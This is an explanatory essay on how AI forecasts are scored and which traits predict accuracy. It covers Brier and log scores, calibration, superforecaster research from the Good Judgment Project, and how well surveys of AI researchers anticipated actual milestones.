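# Which traits and methods predict who forecasts AI progress accurately

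## How forecasts of AI are made and scored

AI forecasters put numbers and dates on claims about what AI systems will be able to do, how widely people will use them and how much money they will earn. Researchers, forecasting platforms and individual writers have made many such forecasts since 2021, and many of the dates have now passed. One early example is a contest that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised in August 2021, when the best AI system solved 6.9% of the problems in MATH, a collection of high-school competition mathematics problems. Professional forecasters expected 12.7% by June 30, 2022, but Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) that the result on that day was 50.3%.

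The forecasters did better than anyone who expected no change, but their forecasts were still far off. Measuring their error, and comparing the forecasters fairly with people who answered other questions, requires tools that mostly come from weather forecasting.

### Questions with a checkable answer

A question is resolvable if people who disagree about AI would still agree on the answer once the date has passed. It needs a quantity, a deadline and a rule for determining the result. For the second year of forecasts, Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) used the highest accuracy that anyone had credibly claimed for any machine learning system by June 30, 2023. The 50.3% result came out on the day of the first deadline, and the outcome would have been very different had it come out a day later.

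Even careful forecasting questions can go wrong. The AI Digest, a publication about AI trends, asked its readers to forecast AI progress in 2025, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data, later reviewed the answers. One question was about the level of persuasion risk OpenAI would assign to its models, but OpenAI dropped that category in April, so the question had no answer. The maintainers of OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, changed most of its tasks in July. On FrontierMath, another test, forecasters started from a score of about 25% from OpenAI's own evaluation, but Epoch AI's evaluations, which often produce lower scores, determined the result. Epoch AI's best score for the same model was 18.7%.

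The person or AI tool that resolves a question can also get it wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites an error rate of 1 to 5% when an AI search tool resolves questions.

### Probabilities, medians and intervals

For a yes-or-no question, the forecaster states one probability. For a quantity, such as a benchmark score, the fuller answer is a probability distribution, which organisers often reduce to a median (the value the forecaster thinks the result is equally likely to exceed or fall short of) and an interval. An 80% interval usually runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Percentiles can also describe where the result fell within the forecast. In the second year, the true MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's own forecast, close to the middle, whereas the 2022 result had fallen in the far tail of the contest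 forecast.

The entry form can distort the forecasts people submit. Hypermind, the platform that hosted the 2021 contest, capped how wide a distribution could be on some questions. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a good general record who had published his own numbers, complained about the cap but conceded that, without it, the 50.3% result on MATH would very likely still have been above his 95th percentile.

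The wording of a question has larger effects. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare two answers from a survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Different framings of a single definition moved the estimates by 10 to 15 years.

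### The Brier score and the log score

Let *p* be the probability that a forecaster gives to an event, and let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Then:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Log score = ln(probability given to what actually happened)

The Brier score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The log score has a maximum of 0 and no minimum, so scores closer to 0 are better. Both are averaged over many questions. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the Brier score to Brier in 1950 and the log score to Good in 1952.

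Suppose Ada gives an event a 10% chance, Ben gives it 30%, and it happens. Ada's Brier score is 0.81 and Ben's is 0.49. Their log scores are −2.30 and −1.20. Ada's score is worse by a factor of about 1.7 under the Brier rule and 1.9 under the log rule. The difference between the two rules would be larger if Ada had given the event a probability closer to zero.

| Probability given | Brier, event happens | Log, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, no event |
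|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | −1.20 | 0.09 | −0.36 |
| 10% | 0.81 | −2.30 | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| 1% | 0.98 | −4.61 | 0.0001 | −0.01 |

If the event happens, lowering the forecast from 10% to 1% raises Ada's Brier score, already near its maximum, by another 0.17 and doubles her loss on the log score. A forecast of 0% would give her a log score of minus infinity.

The choice of scoring rule can change which forecaster scores better. Suppose 12 of 100 possible events happen, and Ada gave each event a 1% chance while Ben gave each 30%. Ada has the better average Brier score (0.118 against 0.138), but Ben has the better average log score (−0.46 against −0.56). Waghmare and Ziegel explain that the true probabilities score best under any sound scoring rule, but that different rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. The forecasting platform Metaculus uses log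 scores because it wants good forecasts of rare events with large consequences, which are the subject of much of the argument about AI.

Both rules are *proper*, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of a plausible rule that isn't proper, in which the score equals the probability assigned to the correct outcome. Someone who thinks a die has a one-in-six chance of landing on six would expect a score of 0.72 from forecasting that probability and 0.80 from forecasting 5%. Under the log score, the honest forecast has the better expected score.

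Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true beliefs, but contests often reward whoever finishes first. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who had chosen answers "to maximize my probability of winning". This tactic works best when the answers to many questions depend on one unknown, such as who wins an election or, in AI forecasting, the overall pace of progress. The contestant assumes one outcome, answers every question accordingly, and scores either very well or badly.

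Both rules have versions for numerical forecasts. The continuous ranked probability score applies the Brier score to the question "will the result be at or below *x*?" for every possible *x* and adds up the scores. Metaculus takes the logarithm of the probability density at the true value, after adding a small constant to prevent extreme scores.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen, and about 80% of that person's 80% intervals contain the true value. In the AI Digest survey, 76.5% of the valid 80% intervals for FrontierMath contained the result, compared with 57.7% for AI company revenue. Each of these percentages pools many people's answers to a single question, so one surprising result makes a large part of the group wrong at once. They are therefore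 weaker evidence of any one person's calibration than fifty intervals from that person would be.

A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated and of little use. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred does. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the others. Her calibration is worse, because one in five of her 10% candidates won and none of the rest did. But her average Brier score is better, at 0.0085 against 0.0099, and so is her log score.

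### Comparing forecasters on different questions

Always forecasting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, but other raw scores are hard to interpret without knowing the questions. If a type of event happens 5% of the time, someone who knows only that rate and always forecasts it will average 0.0475. For events that happen half the time, the same method gives 0.25. Many questions on forecasting platforms have one outcome that is much more likely than the other. Metaculus found that 80% of the yes-or-no questions in its contest for AI forecasting programs in the second quarter of 2025 resolved "No".

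Forecasters who choose their own questions can improve their average scores by avoiding hard ones. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), by Nuño Sempere and Alex Lawsen, proves that a forecaster whose average Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*) should, to protect that average, skip every question whose true probability lies between *p* and 1 − *p*, even when she knows that probability exactly. With an average of 0.16, for instance, she should skip questions with true probabilities between 20% and 80%.

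The usual remedy is to compare people with others who answered the same question. Metaculus' peer score is the average difference between one forecaster's log score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. If Ada and Ben were alone on their question, Ben would get about +110 and Ada −110, because the scores on each question sum to zero. With Brier scores, researchers can subtract the question's mean score from each forecaster's score and divide by the question's standard deviation, as in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020). However, a relative score depends on who else answered, since a weak field is easier to beat.

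One can compare forecasters who share no questions by estimating how hard each question was. The difficulty-adjusted Brier score is the raw score, minus the question's estimated difficulty, plus the average difficulty across questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger introduced it in *How well can large language models predict the future?* for ForecastBench, a running comparison of AI and human forecasters. Its accuracy depends on the difficulty estimates. The top humans on ForecastBench are *superforecasters*, people selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics and economics. They last gave answers in 2024, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that AI systems now face entirely different questions, so the comparison is partly an extrapolation. The objection is fair, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely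 reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concedes that the method becomes less reliable over time.

### Kinds of record

In forecasting tournaments, the organisers write the questions and participants compete for money or standing. Hypermind paid professional forecasters according to their accuracy, with a $5,000 prize pool per question. For the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, including superforecasters and experts in particular risks, to forecast long-term dangers to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* could score 38 near-term questions by mid-2025.

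In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event occurs, and the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. Traders choose whether to take part, and their interests shape the questions. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket leans heavily towards cryptocurrency prices and sport, while Manifold users ask questions such as whether they will go to the gym today.

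**Expert surveys.** Organisers choose respondents for their standing in a field, regardless of their forecasting record. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) goes to published AI researchers. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has over 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, alongside 60 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. LEAP recruits the prominent experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult, which makes its results relevant to policy but doesn't show whether those experts forecast accurately. Open surveys accept anyone who chooses to respond. The AI Digest's 421 respondents came mostly through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans by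 2030, so the survey's median reflects an unusually bullish group.

**Dated public predictions** are blog posts, essays and scenarios in which the author picks the topic, wording and date. They can be very informative, but authors may leave out the numbers that would let others score them. Steinhardt says he found the contest's 2021 forecast of more than 50% on MATH by 2025 surprisingly high, but he had registered no specific forecast of his own, so nobody can score that belief.

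### Measures that recur

- **MATH:** competition mathematics problems at high-school level.
- **MMLU:** multiple-choice exam questions across many academic and professional subjects.
- **FrontierMath:** several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check.
- **SWE-bench Verified:** 500 real software problems in the Python language, which human reviewers checked for errors.
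- **METR's time horizon:** the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models.
- **Company revenue:** usually annualized, meaning that recent sales are scaled up to a full year.

The first four cannot exceed 100%, which limits how far a forecast can fall short. Time horizon and revenue have no upper limit and tend to grow exponentially, so a ratio is a more natural measure of error. The AI Digest's median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, nearly twice as much.

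### Three meanings of "accurate"

A "better" forecaster most often means one with lower error, as measured by a Brier, log or peer score. It can also mean one who is better calibrated, which matters most to people who need to know how far to trust a stated 10%. The conclave shows that a forecaster can lead on either measure and trail on the other. A third meaning is a forecaster whose errors fall in the less harmful direction, which neither error scores nor calibration measures.

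Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, considers a world with a 2% chance of a pandemic or similar catastrophe each year. Someone who always says 2% scores slightly worse in every quiet year than someone who always says 0%, and the wait for a catastrophe averages 50 years. After 50 years with one pandemic, their total Brier scores would be 0.98 and 1.00, so the person who warned of the risk would barely beat the person who denied it. The log score would give the 0% forecast an infinite penalty, but only once the pandemic had arrived.

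Whether it is worse to forecast too high or too low depends on who is using the forecast. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government official and a venture capitalist may accept the same forecast but act differently because they give different weight to security risks and the benefits of innovation. Forecasters in Steinhardt's contest set their numbers too low for MATH and MMLU, and somewhat too high for a test of how well image classifiers withstand deliberate tampering. For anyone worried about safety, both errors were in the worse direction, because the systems became capable sooner, and robust later, than expected.

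## The case for people with proven general forecasting skill

One view is that the most trustworthy AI forecasts come from people who have forecast well before, on any subject. Its best-known defenders are the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, along with Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters. In its strongest form, their view is that forecasting accuracy is a measurable skill that lasts for years and carries over from one subject to another. A good record on elections and wars would then be better evidence that someone can forecast AI accurately than a professorship in machine learning.

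This view grew out of disappointment with experts. In the 1980s Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed about how the Cold War was going, and began to collect their predictions. In 2005 he reported that the specialists had done barely better than chance (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, 2014) argues that public debate gives people many ways to excuse failed forecasts, while a tournament forces them to make claims that others can check.

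### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a four-year tournament in which five university-based teams competed to forecast world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Mellers, won. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) report in *Small steps to accuracy* that the tournament collected over 400,000 predictions on almost 500 questions, across four seasons of nine or ten months.

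IARPA chose the questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012 or whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date. The project's first season began with 2,246 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each received $150 regardless of accuracy, and the best forecasters appeared on a leaderboard.

In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe how they randomly assigned the contest's participants to work alone or in teams, with or without training. After the first season, they took the five best performers from each of the 12 experimental conditions and put them into five elite teams. These 60 people, roughly the top 2%, were the first superforecasters.

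Their scores didn't fall back towards the average in the second season, as they should have if luck had put them at the top. The table gives average Brier scores for that season, on questions that stayed open for at least a month. The project used Brier's original formula, which counts the errors on "yes" and "no" separately, so scores run from 0 to 2 and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.5. All Brier scores in this section use that scale, and halving them makes them comparable with the earlier ones.

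| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

According to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015), superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained individuals were in the last week. The superforecasters kept their lead for a second year.

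Part of this lead came from the superforecasters' circumstances. They worked with other top performers and worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 in ordinary teams. The comparison can't separate the skill they already had from the effect of their new surroundings.

### How stable the skill is

Better evidence of lasting skill comes from the ordinary participants. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, followed 743 people over the first two seasons, excluding the elite teams. After 25 questions had closed, they identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, who had each answered about 15 of them. The two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart over the remaining 174 questions, so a fairly short record was enough to tell good forecasters from bad ones, at least as groups.

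Forecasters who did well on one region, question length or answer format tended to do well on the others, and a single underlying factor accounted for much of the variation. This is the best support for the claim that the skill is general, although every question in the study was about politics or economics.

Atanasov and colleagues split each person's questions into two random halves and found a correlation of 0.75 between accuracy on the two halves. They then predicted accuracy on one half from what people had done on the other. A model based on training and on how people revised their forecasts explained 28% of the variation in accuracy. Adding past accuracy raised that to 57%.

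In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) found that intelligence also predicted accuracy in two seasons of a separate geopolitical tournament. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho concluded in a 2021 talk, *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, that past accuracy consistently predicts future accuracy better than any other factor. The skill also shows up outside forecasting. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, superforecasters matched or beat both less accurate forecasters and undergraduates on laboratory tests of whether people's judgments are consistent and coherent.

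Superforecasters are clearly better than other people at forecasting, but far from perfect. Harford reports that the typical superforecaster scores 68.9 on ForecastBench's accuracy index and an ordinary person 62.8. Constant forecasts of 50% would score 50, and perfect foresight would score 100.

### Intelligence, knowledge and effort

Before each season, the volunteers took tests of reasoning and political knowledge and answered questions about their thinking style. The table gives the correlations that Mellers and Stone's team found between these measures and accuracy, with the signs reversed so that a positive number means better forecasts.

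| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.49 |
| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Number of questions attempted | −0.07 |

Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The researchers measured it with visual patterns and with puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. The knowledge tests were true-or-false quizzes on world affairs. Actively open-minded thinking means fairly weighing evidence that contradicts one's own opinion, and the researchers measured it with a seven-item questionnaire.

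Intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness together explained only about 10% of the differences in accuracy. Adding training, teamwork, updating and deliberation time raised this to about 41%. The traits might matter more in a broader population, because these volunteers were already an unusual group who scored about as well as MIT students on one of the reasoning tests.

Open-mindedness has the weakest support of the three traits, though popular accounts of superforecasting often praise it. Chang, Chen and colleagues found that cognitive ability predicted accuracy in all four seasons, but open-mindedness and grit did not predict it consistently.

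Knowledge of the subject predicted accuracy about as well as intelligence did. But a quiz on current affairs tests what a well-read amateur would know. We can't infer from it how much more accurate a specialist would be after years of work in a field, which is the comparison that matters for AI.

### Small, frequent revisions

Atanasov and colleagues measured how often 515 forecasters changed their forecasts across 481 questions, and how far they moved them each time. Someone who goes from 25% to 45% and then to 9% has made two changes, averaging 28 percentage points. The average participant made two forecasts per question and moved by 20 points at a time. Superforecasters made about five forecasts per question and moved by 11 points.

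Forecasters who updated often and those who made small updates both tended to be more accurate. Frequent updaters were no better than others on their first forecast, but they improved as news came in. Those who made small updates were more accurate from the start, so they had less to correct.

Small revisions are mostly a sign of a good first forecast, so this finding doesn't imply that forecasters should make smaller ones. When the researchers recalculated the scores with each person's revisions made larger or smaller, revisions 20 to 30% larger improved the scores by only about 0.3%.

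The benefit of frequent updating also depends on the format. It appeared on questions that stayed open for weeks while forecasters followed the news. Many AI forecasts are single answers to a survey or contest, with no chance to revise. When Mellers and Stone's team scored only first forecasts, the link between frequent updating and accuracy, the strongest in their table, disappeared, though the other associations held up.

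### What an hour of training did

The project's training is the best evidence that part of the skill can be taught, because the researchers assigned people to it at random. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, describe a module that never took more than an hour. Its later version went by the acronym CHAMPS KNOW. The first six letters stood for general habits:

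- using comparison classes;
- hunting for the right information;
- adjusting forecasts when appropriate;
- using mathematical and statistical models;
- reviewing past mistakes;
- selecting the questions that deserve effort.

The other four covered politics: the people in power, the norms of institutions, other perspectives, and unlikely events.

A comparison class is a set of similar cases, and the frequency of an outcome among them gives a starting probability, or base rate. Chang and colleagues apply this to the claim, made before the 2003 invasion, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. About 13% of all countries had such weapons, as did about 17% of those in the Middle East. Good evidence could justify a much higher probability for Iraq, but analysts should have paused before moving from 17% to near certainty.

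Trained forecasters had better Brier scores than the control group in all four years, by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7%. In the first year, training in probability lowered the average score from 0.42 to 0.38. That is a good result for an hour of training, but it closes only a small part of the gap to the superforecasters.

In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they used. Only the use of comparison classes was associated with significantly better accuracy, and the political principles as a group made no measurable difference. This fits the view that general method matters more than subject knowledge. It is weaker evidence than the main experiment, though, because forecasters chose when to use each principle and may have used comparison classes where good ones were easy to find.

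### What accurate forecasters write

Ticked boxes show only what people think they did, so other researchers examined their written explanations. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) ran text-analysis software on explanations from several IARPA tournaments. They trained a model to detect comparison classes using pairs of explanations, only one of which contained a comparison class. They used each forecaster's first explanation on a question, written before any updating.

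Two forecasters answered a question about whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile in the summer of 2019. One reasoned that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. The other noted that the last such launch had been in 2017. The second forecaster took what psychologists call the outside view, which starts from how often similar events happen rather than from the details of the case.

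When explaining their forecasts, top forecasters used comparison classes more often and wrote more about the past. They also scored higher on "dialectical complexity", which means weighing opposing considerations against each other. Training and teamwork made other people's explanations more like those of top forecasters.

### Bias, information and noise

A forecaster can become more accurate by correcting a consistent bias, by learning more, or by becoming less erratic. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) built a statistical model in *Bias, Information, Noise* to separate these three effects. They illustrate it with a game in which someone flips a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. The Brier scores in the table follow from this example.

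| Forecaster | Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | Always 25% | 0.375 |
| Sees the first flip | 0% or 50% | 0.25 |
| Wrongly believes heads has a 60% chance | Always 36% | 0.40 |
| Sees an unrelated flip and takes it for the first | 0% or 50% | 0.50 |

The second forecaster has information, the third is biased and the fourth is noisy. The fourth makes the same mix of forecasts as the second, but the fourth's forecasts are unrelated to the outcomes, so they are worse than those of someone who knows nothing about the flips.

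For real events, the model assumes a hidden quantity *Z\**, the sum of every signal that bears on the outcome, and the event happens if *Z\** is above zero. The forecaster works from an imperfect reading of it, *Z*₀. Then:

Bias = mean of *Z*₀ − mean of *Z\**

Information = covariance of *Z*₀ and *Z\** (how far they move together)

Noise = variance of *Z*₀ − covariance of *Z*₀ and *Z\**

Separating bias from noise requires forecasts of many events. Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the Good Judgment Project and found that training, teamwork and the selection of superforecasters each improved accuracy mainly by reducing noise, even though the training was designed to correct bias. According to *Forecasting Accuracy*, a summary on the blog Entropic Thoughts, training reduced noise slightly and teamwork reduced it a lot. Teamwork also added information to short-range forecasts and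 reduced bias in long-range ones, and the superforecasters' advantage came from broadly similar effects.

This result makes the skill look more general, since a person who is less erratic about elections will probably be less erratic about benchmarks. But if nearly everyone underestimates the pace of AI, that shared error is a bias, and steadier judgment will make their forecasts more consistent without correcting it.

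### A one-hour test of forecasting skill

Tournaments take months to identify good forecasters. A team led by Mark Himmelstein at the Forecasting Research Institute developed a method that takes one hour, which they present in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*. The team also wanted the method to help explain why some people forecast consistently well, which tournaments do little to show.

The test builds on the link between accuracy and performance on short cognitive tasks. Another way to find good forecasters early is to ask people what others will forecast. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, an account of the research in the newsletter Telling the Future, someone who can predict a crowd's average forecast can evidently produce a fairly accurate forecast. Scoring people this way is almost as effective as waiting to score their forecasts against the outcomes.

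The method relies on the crowd being roughly right, as crowds usually are about geopolitics. If the crowd is badly wrong about AI, its expectations are a poor guide to what will happen.

### Whether the skill carries over to AI

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whom Mellers and Stone's team cite, argued that skill develops only where the environment is stable enough to learn from and people get plenty of practice. The Good Judgment Project offered good conditions for learning. Half of the questions that Atanasov and colleagues studied lasted 81 days or less, and forecasters saw their scores throughout. But many important questions about AI take years to resolve, and by then the systems they concern are out of date.

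The second difficulty is that base rates are less reliable in AI, where the rate of change itself can change, than on most geopolitical questions, where a frequency from the last ten years is a sensible guide to the next three months. The professional forecasters in Steinhardt's 2021 contest, for example, expected far too little progress on the MATH benchmark. They might have done better by looking at how quickly scores rose on earlier benchmarks, but knowing to choose that comparison takes some knowledge of AI, so general forecasting skill alone wouldn't be enough.

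Caution about dramatic news may also be less useful when forecasting AI. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes what happened after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023. Futures prices shifted to imply that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates, while the superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and turned out to be right. The company has an interest in telling such stories, but this one fits the research on updating. With AI, however, a surprising result is sometimes the first sign of a faster trend, and a forecaster who waits for more evidence will be late to recognise it.

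One of the project's questions asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the base rate, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than the untrained individuals at 1.31. Moving towards "no" as a deadline approaches is correct on average, but it leads to a poor score when the event happens late.

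Still, superforecasters did more than predict that nothing would change. Atanasov and colleagues separated questions where the status quo held from those where it changed, and forecasters who made smaller revisions tended to be more accurate in both groups.

Tetlock himself has described the method's limits. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) accept in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments suit short-run events and that feedback on existential risks comes slowly. They expect the most useful people to be good short-range updaters rather than visionaries, and argue that even modest improvements in forecasts one to five years ahead would be worthwhile. They also want forecasters to practise telling stable systems from ones with self-reinforcing loops that can quickly get out of control. Some researchers expect such a loop in AI if AI systems speed up AI research.

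Specialists sometimes do better over longer periods. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, though not on everything. Nuclear proliferation is a technical subject with few important actors, so it resembles AI more closely than most of the Good Judgment Project's questions do.

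None of the studies described here set out to test a trait or a training module on AI questions. Only 15 of the 399 questions in the 2019 tournament that Karvetski and colleagues describe were about technology, and the two examples they give of these concern a nuclear accident and a telecoms merger. In *Forecasting Training Survey*, Barker, Karger and colleagues (2025) announced a newer study of training, but that study's stated subject is accuracy in general.

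Comparing superforecasters' AI forecasts with those of AI experts, as a later section does, can't fill this gap alone, because the two groups differ in knowledge of AI as well as in forecasting skill. A direct test would measure both traits in the same people and ask them all the same AI questions.

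## The case for AI researchers and company insiders

The main alternative to general forecasting skill as a predictor of accuracy is knowledge of AI. On this view, a superforecaster who follows AI in the news is months behind the people who build it. Researchers know which methods are working, why they work and what might stop them. Company leaders also know how much computing power they have ordered, what the next training run will cost, and how well a model performs before outsiders have heard of it. If progress depends mostly on these facts, the people who know them should forecast it best.

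Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) argue in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that researchers' familiarity with the technology lets them make educated guesses about its future, but concede that their expertise is in AI research, not forecasting. Published researchers and company leaders should be considered separately, because in recent years the researchers have mostly expected progress later than it came, while the leaders have mostly expected it sooner.

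The founders of the field were far too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer first beat the world champion 29 years after their deadline, in 1997, and the theorem also took much longer than ten years. In 1965 Simon expected machines to be capable of any human work within 20 years. With these examples in mind, many people still assume that AI experts exaggerate.

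### How the researcher surveys work

The best record of what ordinary AI researchers expect is the ESPAI survey, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The first two rounds went to people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The 2023 round added four venues, and Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 people. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team kept the invitation vague and paid respondents so that people with strong views about AI risk wouldn't dominate the sample.

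| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance AI can do every task | 50% chance AI can do every job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2024 round had more than 1,000 respondents.

Most of the questions with checkable answers are about specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school essay. Respondents estimate when each task will be "feasible", meaning one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to. Half give the years by which they think there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the task will be feasible. The other half give the chance that it will be feasible within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023 each person answered for four of 39 tasks, so each task received about 250 estimates.

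The analysts then fit a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers and average the curves. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) points out that both steps require judgment, so the published dates depend partly on the analysts' choices.

Low response rates can't explain why the survey's dates were too late. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply, and those who did reply expected AI to outperform humans at every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did. AI Impacts infers that an unbiased sample would have given somewhat earlier dates.

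### Early, late and on time

The 2016 survey at first looked impressively accurate. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the writer Scott Alexander checked its 32 milestones against the years by which the median respondent had given each a 50% chance of happening. Six had happened earlier than expected, and six had happened later or were overdue. Only one result fell outside the respondents' 10% to 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then, and it hadn't.

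Levermore (2023) separately reached a similar conclusion. He judged that the researchers had expected about nine milestones by February 2023 and that ten had happened. Their Brier score was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get. The score would have been worse if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long or to come 1.5 times as fast.

That is good evidence that the experts judged the overall pace well, but it doesn't show that they knew much about which milestones AI would reach first. Nine of the 32 milestones were reached, or 28%, and a forecast of 28% for every milestone would have scored about 0.20, almost the same as the experts. Levermore's method penalises the experts a little, because he rounded many of their probabilities down. He also found that progress had been faster than they expected in writing and coding, and slower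 in games and robotics.

The 2022 survey repeated the questions, but its forecasts were much less accurate. The table lists some of the milestones and when Alexander judged that AI reached them.

| Milestone | 2016 survey's date | 2022 survey's date | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
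| Answer questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its own moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |

By Alexander's count, nine milestones came earlier than the 2022 respondents expected, and none came late or on time. The respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Some had already happened when the survey went out, including the poker victory, which they expected in 2027.

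Milestones that AI had already achieved may have confused respondents who assumed the survey would ask only about the future. But ChatGPT, which OpenAI released three months after the survey closed, achieved five others that respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. The order in which respondents expected AI to achieve the tasks also barely correlated with the order in which it did (0.1 to 0.2).

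Alexander suspects that many respondents weren't really forecasting. A researcher who works on robot arms may never have thought about when AI will write songs, so they pick a number of years that sounds right for a hard but possible task. People who answer this way will give the same number of years whenever someone asks. The dates partly support him. Between 2016 and 2022, the median milestone's expected date moved back by three years, but it would have moved back by six if respondents had simply repeated the same number of years. If he is right, the 2016 respondents succeeded partly because of the year in which Grace happened to survey them.

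The later scoring also has to include the 2016 survey's long-range forecasts, which neither Alexander nor Levermore could check. Respondents expected AI to be proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals in about 2066, but it was doing so by 2026.

### What moves the dates

In the six years between the first two surveys, the forecast date for AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans moved by one year. Between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, it moved by 13 years, from 2060 to 2047.

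The respondents' forecasts for particular tasks changed far less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, the expected date moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average date moved one year earlier. If researchers based their forecasts of human-level AI on their forecasts for particular tasks, the two should have moved together more closely. The 13-year shift looks more like a change in their general impression of the field.

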